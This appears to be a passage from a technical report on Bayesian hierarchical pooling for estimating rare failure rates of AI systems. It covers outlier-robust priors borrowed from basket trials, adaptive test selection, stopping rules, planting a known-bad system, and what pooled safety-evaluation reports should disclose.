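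### Known attributes and inferred clusters

When evaluators know how systems differ, covariates and family effects are the simplest remedy, but they work only if several systems share the attribute. Suppose system H alone had no safety training, and the model adds a term β for this to H's logit. If the prior on β is flat, only H's own results determine β, which is equivalent to no pooling, and H's estimate is its observed 5% whether it has 40 trials or 200. With a normal prior on β, H's prior variance is τ² plus the variance of β, so the evaluator's guess about the effect of safety training determines how much H borrows from the other systems. Family effects have the same limitation, since two or three families provide little information about the variance between families.

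If the families are unknown, the model can infer them. *Product Kernel Interpolation for Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2018) uses the covariance

k_cluster(x, x′), if i and j are in the same cluster, plus k_indiv(x, x′), if i and j are the same system.

A sampler repeatedly takes one system out of its cluster, calculates how probable its results are under each cluster, and uses those probabilities to draw a new assignment. The clustered model predicted slightly better than a standard multi-output Gaussian process and much better than a single Gaussian process fitted to all the data.

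MagmaClust extends Magma by replacing the shared mean m with several cluster means m_c. It alternates between estimating these means and estimating the probability that each system belongs to each cluster, then weights each cluster's prediction by that probability. *Comparative study of clustering models for multivariate time series* (2023) applies MagmaClust to unlabelled data from connected medical devices and evaluates the clusters by how well they predict, because the correct grouping is unknown. MagmaClust assigns each whole series to one cluster, whereas the other method in that study can change the cluster at every time step. An evaluator faces the same choice if a system resembles one family on easy tasks and another on hard ones.

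Averaging over clusters matters when failures are rare. Suppose the systems in one cluster fail 1% of the time and those in another fail 5% of the time, and a new system is equally likely to belong to either. After 40 trials without a failure, the new system still has a 16% chance of belonging to the worse cluster. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (2022), which also uses a mixture of Gaussian processes, simplifies prediction by keeping only the component with the highest likelihood. In this example, that would give an estimate of 1% and ignore the 16% chance that the rate is 5%. Clusters also don't help with a system that resembles no other, so ProEval gives no estimate when a cluster has fewer than three members.

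### Heavy tails

Under a normal population, the pull towards the group grows in proportion to a system's distance from it. A heavy-tailed population, such as a Student-t, weakens the pull on distant systems. Let D be the distance of the observed logit from the group mean. With ν degrees of freedom and scale τ, the peak of the posterior lies at the distance d that solves

(D − d)/s² = (ν + 1)d/(ντ² + d²).

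The right-hand side is the pull of the prior. As d grows, it rises to a maximum at d = τ√ν and then falls towards zero. For a normal prior it would be d/τ², which keeps rising.

With ν = 3 and τ = 0.5, the peak for H is 1.7% after 2 failures in 40 trials and 4.1% after 10 in 200, compared with 1.7% and 3.1% under the normal population. Heavy tails therefore make no visible difference to H's estimate until H's own evidence is strong.

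Reliability engineers developed this idea for equipment failures. *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates* (Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh, 1986) treats the failure rates of similar items as draws from a common population. An item whose rate is clearly far from the rest can, in Gaver's words, "resist pooling". The 1987 journal version is known for its data on ten pumps at a nuclear power plant, whose observed failure rates differ by up to a factor of 40. One pump failed 22 times in about 10,500 hours, or 2.1 times per thousand hours. Another failed once in about 1,050 hours, or 0.95 times per thousand hours. The noise variance of a log failure rate is roughly one over the number of failures, or 0.05 for the first pump and 1 for the second, so only the first has enough evidence to resist pooling.

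Gaver, Jacobs and O'Muircheartaigh (1990), in *Regression analysis of hierarchical poisson-like event rate data*, compared a gamma population distribution with a heavy-tailed one for predicting future failures. Data from eight or ten units contain almost no information about how heavy the tails are, so the analyst has to choose.

### A cap on movement

Efron and Morris's limit doesn't need a new population, and it kept most of the gain on the baseball data. The analyst chooses a number D, calculates the ordinary shrunken estimate, and lets it move at most D standard errors from the system's own result.

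For a fixed group mean and weight, a short argument bounds the harm. The movement g never exceeds Ds in size and never decreases as the observed result y rises, so its covariance with y can't be negative. The expected squared error is therefore

s² − 2Cov(y, g) + E(g²) ≤ (1 + D²)s².

With the cap set at D = 1, a system's expected squared error is at most twice that of its raw result, however unusual the system is. Without a cap, the error has no upper limit. For H, the D = 1 cap gives estimates of 2.5% after 2 failures in 40 and 3.7% after 10 in 200.

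Unlike heavy tails, the cap changes H's estimate in the sparse version, because it applies whether H is bad or merely unlucky. It also loses some of the benefit of pooling for ordinary systems with unlucky results. It can't provide an exceedance probability, because it adjusts a point estimate and doesn't produce a posterior distribution.

### The exchangeable/non-exchangeable mixture

Cancer researchers face a similar problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several types of cancer that share a mutation. Each type may have only 10 to 30 patients, and the drug may work on some types but not others. In 2016 Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a prior that gives each group some probability of not belonging with the rest. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2024), in *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing*, set out the model. In terms of systems and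 failures, it is:

k_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j), with θ_j = ln(p_j/(1 − p_j))

with probability π_j: θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

with probability 1 − π_j: θ_j ~ N(m_j, v_j)

μ ~ N(m₀, v₀), τ ~ half-normal with scale 1.

System j belongs to the exchangeable component with probability π_j. Systems in this component share μ and τ, and the model pools them as usual. Otherwise, system j belongs to the non-exchangeable component, where the analyst fixes m_j and v_j in advance, so the system neither borrows from the others nor affects the estimates of μ and τ. An outlier in this component therefore doesn't inflate τ, which would weaken the pooling among the ordinary systems.

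If the group's μ and τ are known, the posterior probability that a system with observed logit y belongs to the group follows from Bayes' rule:

r = π N(y; μ, τ² + s²) / [π N(y; μ, τ² + s²) + (1 − π) N(y; m, v + s²)].

π is usually set to 0.5, as *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* also advises, because trial designers seldom know how likely a group is to be exchangeable. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* instead puts a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on the weights. Daniells and colleagues cite a proof that only the mean of such a prior affects the results. This makes sense if each system has its own weight, since each system provides only one draw for learning its weight.

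### System H under the mixture

Suppose the evaluator gives 80% of the prior weight to the group, which has a mean failure rate of 1% and τ = 0.5. The other 20% goes to a component with the same centre but a variance of 4, which puts 95% of that component's failure rates between 0.02% and 34%. The calculations use the normal approximation.

| | H, 2 failures in 40 | H, 10 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|
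| Posterior weight on the group | 69% | 29% |
| Estimate if H belongs to the group | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| The two estimates averaged with these weights | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Probability of a rate above 3%, group prior alone | 8% | 56% |
| Probability of a rate above 3%, mixture | 27% | 83% |

After 2 failures in 40 trials, the mixture still puts most of its weight on H belonging to the group, and its estimate of H's failure rate is half the observed 5%. After 10 failures in 200 trials, most of the weight is on H being unlike the group, and the estimate is close to the observed rate. Pooling therefore has much less effect on H's estimate only once H's own data are strong. The exceedance probability is more useful in the 40-trial case, because it more than triples while H still probably belongs to the group.

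Estimates for ordinary systems become only slightly less precise. Systems A to G, with 2 failures in 200 trials each, keep 91% of their weight on the group, and their posterior variance rises by 16%. A new system with no trials has a 6.8% probability of failing more than 3% of the time, compared with 1.3% under the group prior alone.

These results depend on the width of the non-exchangeable component. Neuenschwander and colleagues suggested centring it on a plausible rate ρ and giving it a variance of 1/ρ + 1/(1 − ρ), so that it carries as much information as one trial. The variance is 4.8 at a response rate of 30%, but 101 at a failure rate of 1%, which spreads the probability over implausibly low or high rates and leaves little near 5%.

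| Prior weight on the group | Variance of the other component | Weight on the group and estimate, 2 in 40 | Weight on the group and estimate, 10 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 69%, 2.5% | 29%, 4.3% |
| 50% | 4 | 36%, 3.3% | 9%, 4.6% |
| 80% | 101 | 89%, 2.1% | 60%, 3.9% |

Making this component vaguer out of caution therefore increases the pooling. With the variance of 101, H still has 60% of its weight on the group even after 10 failures in 200. For rare failures, the component should cover the rates that a bad system might plausibly have and little else.

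### Error rates in simulated trials

Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*, simulated trials with six cancer types and up to 24 patients per type. The response rate was 40% for types on which the drug worked and 20% for the rest. They set each decision threshold so that the method would wrongly flag 10% of types if the drug worked on none. They also tested their own prior, which correlates two types more strongly when their results are similar.

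In AI evaluation, a type that responds corresponds to a system that fails too often. Each cell below gives the share of responding types that the method detected, then the share of non-responding types that it wrongly flagged.

| Method | 1 of 6 responds | 3 of 6 respond | 5 of 6 respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 82%, 10% | 81%, 10% | 82%, 10% |
| Plain pooling | 71%, 19% | 90%, 36% | 97%, 63% |
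| Mixture | 79%, 14% | 88%, 23% | 94%, 34% |
| Correlated prior | 79%, 15% | 89%, 19% | 91%, 26% |

The mixture removes much of the harm from plain pooling, but when only one type responds, separate analysis detects it more often than the mixture does and raises fewer false alarms. This case most resembles a single bad system among ordinary ones. Pooling helps when several groups depart in the same direction. Among the methods that borrow, the correlated prior raises the fewest false alarms when three or five types respond, though it uses the same results twice, to set the correlations and again in the likelihood.

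Schmitt and Baumann (2024), in *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes*, found even less difference between the mixture and plain pooling. They divided 100 patients unequally among five groups and tuned each method to maximize the average number of groups classified correctly across six response patterns. The tuned mixture put 80% or 90% of its prior weight on exchangeability, and its average number of correct classifications differed from that of plain pooling by less than 0.01 out of five.

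One of their patterns resembles the sparse version of H. One group of 10 patients had a response rate of 40%, while the other groups had 10 to 30 patients and a rate of 15%. Plain pooling detected the unusual group 24.3% of the time, and the mixture detected it 23.9% of the time. The best method overall, which limits borrowing by sample size, detected it 38.9% of the time. Tuning for average accuracy evidently removed most of the mixture's protection for small outliers, so an evaluator who cares most about missed dangers should tune to reduce them instead.

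The sample-size limit lets a small group borrow no more patients from each larger group than it has itself. H has 40 trials, so it could borrow at most 40 from each of systems A to G, or 280 in total. If H borrowed all 280, its estimate would be 4.8 failures in 320 trials, or 1.5%. The method also reduces borrowing when results differ, which would raise this estimate, but a limit on total borrowing would be safer when there are many other systems.

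Every method that borrows has trouble when some groups respond and others do not. Schmitt and Baumann set thresholds to keep the chance of any false positive at 5% when no group responds. When the larger groups responded and the two smallest did not, that chance was 24% for the sample-size limit and 28% for the mixture. Daniells and colleagues therefore choose thresholds by their average error rate over several patterns, including mixed ones, and report far fewer errors with a small loss of power. AI evaluators could likewise choose an alarm threshold by simulating groups that contain one or two bad systems.

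### Extending the mixture to whole functions

Recent versions of the mixture allow a group to be unusual in only some respects. Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng (2025), in *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*, model toxicity and efficacy together, with four components in which both, only toxicity, only efficacy, or neither is exchangeable. An evaluator could use the same structure for a system with an ordinary rate of harmful answers but an unusual rate of needless refusals. *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing* adds data from earlier trials.

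Cao, Zheng and Mozgunov (2026), in *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing*, apply the mixture to whole dose-response curves. A group can borrow the entire curve, only its shape, or nothing, each with a prior probability of one third. They simulated four groups, five doses and 70 arrangements of the best dose. Compared with no borrowing, the mixture raised the average score for choosing the right dose from 0.31 to 0.38 and did better in 67 arrangements. It also reduced the rate of choosing overly toxic doses from 11.5% to 3.6%. In the arrangements where it did worse, some groups needed low doses and others high ones, and borrowing pulled both towards the middle. When the second dose was best for three groups and the fifth was best for one, the mixture chose the right dose for that one group up to 6.4 percentage points less often.

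These curves have only two or three parameters each. Extending the mixture to the deviation processes of a multi-output Gaussian process is a proposal, with Cao and colleagues' curves as its nearest tested relative. Each system's function would have the prior

with probability π: f_j(x) = m(x) + d_j(x), with d_j ~ GP(0, k1)

with probability 1 − π: f_j ~ GP(c, k_N), independent of m,

where GP(a, k) is a Gaussian process with mean a and kernel k, c is a fixed typical logit, and k_N has a variance of about 4. The posterior weight r has the same form as before. The observed logit becomes the vector of system j's results, and the variances become covariance matrices. In the group component, the mean is the other systems' estimate of m at those inputs, and the covariance includes their uncertainty about m.

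Once the analyst fixes which systems belong to the group, the rest is an ordinary shared-mean model, and Magma's formulas apply if the noise is normal. Eight systems have 2⁸ = 256 possible allocations, so the analyst can fit the model for each one and average the results. With 84 systems there are about 2 × 10²⁵, so the analyst would have to sample allocations, as in the clustered model. With binomial counts, the weights on the allocations also need a Laplace approximation or MCMC.

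Giving each system one weight for its whole function creates a new risk. Suppose H takes 200 trials on each of several kinds of task, and the group typically fails 1% of the time on each. H fails 10 times on one kind and 2 times on each of the others. The table treats deviations on different kinds of task as independent and uses the same 80% prior weight.

| Other kinds of task, with 2 failures in 200 on each | Weight on the group | Estimate for the task with 10 failures |
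|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 86% | 3.4% |

H's ordinary results elsewhere count as evidence that it belongs to the group, so they increase the shrinkage where H is unusual. A system that misbehaves only in rare circumstances would show this pattern. One solution is to give each kind of task its own weight, but then there is less evidence for estimating each weight. Another is to add a component like Cao and colleagues' partial borrowing, in which a system shares the shape of m but has its own overall level. That would suit a system that is worse everywhere, but not one with a single dangerous weakness.

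## Deciding where to test next and what to report

The pooled posterior gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every system at every input, so an evaluator with trials left can use it to choose the next test. Whether the remaining trials go to an unusual system depends on which quantity the evaluator tries to reduce.

### When test selection ignores the results

If a Gaussian process's hyperparameters are fixed, its posterior variance doesn't depend on the test results. An evaluator who always tests where that variance is highest can therefore plan every test in advance, as with ProEval's choice of questions. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) makes the same point. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026) call rules of this kind open-loop in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*.

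Suppose evaluators run one noisy test on each of eight systems, and system H's logit comes out 3 higher than the others', which means about 20 times the odds of failure. The posterior variance is still the same for all eight, so a rule that chooses tests by posterior variance gives no reason to retest H before the others. The choice also stays the same when the model is badly wrong, as *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) shows for Bayesian linear regression.

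Refitting the hyperparameters after each round lets the results influence the choice of the next test, but Jarl and colleagues found that it changed little. It can also do harm. *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates* (2018) warns of a feedback loop in which bad hyperparameters lead to tests that reinforce them. In a pooled evaluation, the first few results may look alike by chance, so that the fitted τ is zero and the model pools completely. The evaluator then sees little reason to collect the data that would correct τ.

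Variance is also highest at the edges of the input range, which have data on only one side. Jarl and colleagues found that this can make step-by-step selection worse than a plan fixed in advance when there are few tests. They scale down the variance near the edges and add tests where the posterior mean changes quickly. For failure rates, that would concentrate tests around the difficulty at which a system starts to fail.

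### Variance, exceedance probability and expected loss

With a binomial likelihood, the variance does depend on the results, but not in a helpful way. A system that fails more often has a smaller variance on the logit scale, because its results are more informative there.

Suppose three systems have each taken 40 trials, with 0, 1 and 2 failures, and come from the usual population with a mean of 1% and τ = 0.5. The evaluator must release each system or hold it back. As before, the threshold is 3% and a miss is c = 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off for the exceedance probability P is 1/51, or 1.96%. The expected loss of the better decision is

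L = min(1 − P, cP),

measured in acceptable systems held back. To value another batch of trials, the evaluator calculates the probability of each possible number of new failures, averages the resulting values of L, and subtracts that average from the current L.

| Result so far | Variance of the logit | Probability of a rate above 3% | Expected loss now | Expected reduction from 40 more trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
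| 0 failures in 40 | 0.228 | 0.5% | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 1 failure in 40 | 0.223 | 1.6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 failures in 40 | 0.217 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Each rule selects a different system. The variance rule selects the system with no failures, and the exceedance probability rule selects the one with two. The expected loss rule selects the system with one failure, because it is just below the cut-off and new results could easily change the decision. For the system with two failures, even 40 more trials without a failure would leave P at about 2.0%, so the evaluator would still hold it back. A longer batch could clear it, so an evaluator should compare batches of several sizes.

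The order reverses if the evaluator measures variance in the failure rate instead of its logit, because the same spread of logits covers a wider range of rates when the rates are higher.

Perception researchers face a similar problem when they use yes-or-no answers to find the faintest stimulus a person can detect. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, point out that reducing variance in general can waste tests far from the threshold. One of their rules picks the test that most reduces the expected number of inputs placed on the wrong side of the threshold, which is the loss above with c = 1. They derive exact formulas for how one more yes-or-no answer would change the probability that an input is above the threshold, so a computer can score many candidate tests quickly. Rules that counted only the effect at the tested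 input tended to choose the edges of the input space, while rules that counted the effect at all inputs chose points near the threshold. In a pooled model, the rule should also count the effect on estimates for the other systems.

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether any system in a group is bad. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (2019) studies that question and bounds the probability of a wrong answer, but it treats the options as independent and so does not pool results across them.

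*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tests a policy that uses expected loss to choose the next scenario for an AI agent that handles airline bookings. Each of 70 scenarios has an impact score from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. At each step, the policy draws a failure probability for every scenario from its posterior, multiplies it by the impact score, and tests the scenario with the highest product. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared policies by replaying 824 recorded trials.

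| Policy, with 50 trials | Share of the highest possible impact-weighted failures found |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of trials | 24.9% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% |
| Highest observed failure rate × impact | 82.1% |
| Sampled failure probability × impact | 81.8% |
| The same, with scenario features in the prior | 86.1% |

Most of the gain comes from following up failures and weighting them by impact, and the more elaborate policies add little at this budget of 50 trials. But failures were common in these data, at roughly 42% of trials, so the policy had many to learn from. If the failure rate were 0.1%, 50 trials would usually contain no failures, and the choice of what to test next would depend almost entirely on the impact scores and the prior. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn against treating a scenario as safe because the policy rarely tested it.

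### Hidden failures on AIRBench

The same question arises for the prompts within one system's evaluation. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, on two small language models. It sampled five responses to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run.

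| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 samples per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 samples per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |
| Clean prompts after 5 samples | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Clean prompts that failed in the 150-sample run | 790 | 214 |

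The overall failure rate hardly changed, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing all five of five samples and a 5% chance of passing all 150 of 150. Such prompts contribute little to the overall rate, so five samples per prompt can estimate that rate well and still miss most of them.

Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict which clean prompts would fail. They trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on the five-sample results, using each prompt's embedding and simple features of its wording. They scored each prompt with a model trained only on prompts with other intents. For Qwen, the top-ranked tenth of the clean prompts contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25.4%, compared with 10% expected from a random tenth. For Gemma, the share was 18.7%.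 Running 150 samples per prompt on only that tenth would take about 74,000 responses for Qwen instead of 738,000, but would miss the other 589 hidden failures.

A much simpler method did almost as well, finding 190 of Qwen's hidden failures. It ranked prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. The study didn't test a Gaussian process with a kernel over embeddings, but one would probably find a similar number, because it uses similarity in much the same way. The study also didn't test adding other systems' results on the same prompts, which is a natural next step.

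Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the automated judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses. With 150 responses per prompt, a judge that wrongly flags one response in 1,000 would wrongly flag at least one response on 14% of prompts. But only 3.8% of Gemma's clean prompts failed later, compared with 16.0% of Qwen's. If the judge is equally reliable on both models, false alarms explain at most about a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures.

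### When to stop testing

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. It refits a hierarchical Bayesian model as results arrive. By default, it stops testing a system on a task when the 97% interval for the average score is narrower than a chosen width or has almost stopped shrinking. The main experiments used a width of 5 percentage points. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by only 0.6 points on average.

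Those savings are useful for ordinary scores, but the rule is unsafe for rare failures. An interval 5 points wide does little to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 2% one. With a uniform prior, 68 passes in a row narrow the interval that far, and a system that fails 1% of the time has a 50% chance of passing all 68. Pooling makes the problem worse. In the population with a mean of 1% and τ = 0.5, the 97% interval for a new system runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. That is already narrower than 5 points, so an evaluator who combined this prior with the width rule would stop before the first trial.

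optstop has a safeguard for rare events, but it applies only when the estimated score is below 1%. It then multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. Pilditch designed it for capability tests, where a rare success matters more than a rare failure. If evaluators score a pass as 1, a system that fails 1% of the time scores 99% and gets no extra caution. They should therefore score failures as 1 when using the tool for safety tests.

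Even with failures scored as 1, the tool can stop too early and overestimate a rare failure rate. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, it stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, compared with 910 trials and 0.8% with it. But that simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. The default limit is 1%, so an estimate of 2.7% wouldn't activate it. The model also keeps every item's rate at or above 0.25%, so it can't represent a failure rate of 0.1%. In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

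A rule for rare failures should stop when the evaluator can make a decision. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) takes this approach, sorting inputs into those above a threshold, those below it and those still undecided. For a pooled evaluation, a cautious version would clear a system only when two conditions hold:

- Its exceedance probability is below the cut-off for every plausible value of τ.
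- Its own trials, without pooling, give a 95% upper bound below the threshold.

The second condition requires at least 99 trials for a threshold of 3% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. This gives up much of the saving from pooling, but it means that evaluators who choose the wrong population can't clear a dangerous system after a handful of trials. Pooling can still help them decide which systems to test first.

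### Planting a bad system

An evaluator can check the whole procedure by adding a system with a known fault and counting how often the procedure finds it. The basic version uses simulated data:

1. Draw failure rates for the ordinary systems from the assumed population, and give the planted system a rate that should trigger action, such as 5%.
2. Simulate results with the planned numbers of trials, including any rules for choosing further tests and for stopping.
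3. Fit the pooled model, including τ, and apply the rule for flagging systems.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and record how often the rule flags the planted system and the ordinary ones.
5. Vary the planted fault, for example by limiting it to one kind of task.

If the population is fixed, direct calculation can replace the simulation. Suppose the evaluator flags a system when the peak of its posterior on the logit scale is above 2%. The peak is at 2% when the number of failures equals

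np + (logit(p) − μ)/τ² = 40 × 0.02 + 0.70/0.25 ≈ 3.6,

so with 40 trials it takes four failures. The table compares this rule with two others.

| Rule for flagging a system | Trials | Failures needed | Chance of flagging a 5% system | Chance of flagging a 1% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior peak above 2% | 40 | 4 | 14% | 0.07% |
| Probability of a rate above 3% is over 2% | 40 | 2 | 60% | 6% |
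| Raw rate above 2% | 40 | 1 | 87% | 33% |
| Posterior peak above 2% | 200 | 7 | 88% | 0.4% |
| Probability of a rate above 3% is over 2% | 200 | 5 | 97% | 5% |
| Raw rate above 2% | 200 | 5 | 97% | 5% |

With 40 trials, the posterior peak misses the planted system six times out of seven. The raw rate usually finds it but also flags a third of the ordinary systems, about two of the seven. The exceedance probability comes from the same pooled posterior as the peak but finds the planted system four times as often. With 200 trials, the choice of rule matters much less.

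Simulated counts can't show whether the judge recognizes failures. To test that as well, evaluators can replace 5% of an ordinary system's responses with ones they know are harmful, then run the full evaluation. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, the planted system appears to fail 2.5% of the time, and the chance that its posterior peak is above 2% after 40 trials falls from 14% to 1.7%.

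### What a report should contain

A pooled estimate on its own hides how much of it comes from other systems. A report should let readers separate the system's own results from the borrowed information, and see how the conclusion depends on the evaluator's choices. For system H with 2 failures in 40 trials, the main entries would be:

| Item | System H |
|---|---|
| Raw count | 2 failures in 40 trials |
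| Unpooled 95% interval | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| Pooled estimate and 95% interval, τ = 0.5 | 1.4% (0.6% to 3.4%) |
| Pooled estimate, τ = 1 | 2.6% |
| Probability of a rate above 3% | 5% with τ = 0.5, 37% with τ = 1 |
| Reference systems | A to G, with the reason for choosing each and a list of those left out |
| Cost of a missed failure | 50 times the cost of holding back an acceptable system |
| Decision | Hold back, because both probabilities are above 2% |

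The two intervals have nearly the same lower end, but the upper end falls from 16.9% to 3.4% because of what the evaluator assumes about the other systems. The evaluator should also report how they chose τ and the results of any exchangeability tests.

A report should break down raw counts by kind of test and explain why each kind got the number of trials it did. As with ProEval's search for failures, the share of failures among adaptively chosen tests isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. In the airline replay, almost nine in ten of the trials chosen by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's best policy at the 50-trial budget ended in failure, about twice the share under equal allocation.

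The choice of reference systems needs scrutiny because a developer can lower its own system's estimate by choosing safe ones. Suppose H's developer replaces systems A to G with others that typically fail 0.1% of the time, and keeps τ at 0.5. H's pooled estimate falls from 1.4% to 0.16%, although H still failed 2 of its 40 trials. Adding several near-copies of one safe system has a similar effect, and it also makes the fitted τ smaller, which increases the shrinkage. Huang and colleagues found negative transfer with poorly matched reference systems, which shows how much this choice can matter even without manipulation.

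An independent evaluator should use a written rule to choose the reference systems before seeing the new system's results. The report should give the estimate for several reasonable reference groups and with each reference system left out in turn. If one group makes the new system look acceptable and another doesn't, the evaluator should run more trials on the new system. The report should also show the raw count and the unpooled interval beside every pooled estimate, because they don't depend on the choice of reference systems.
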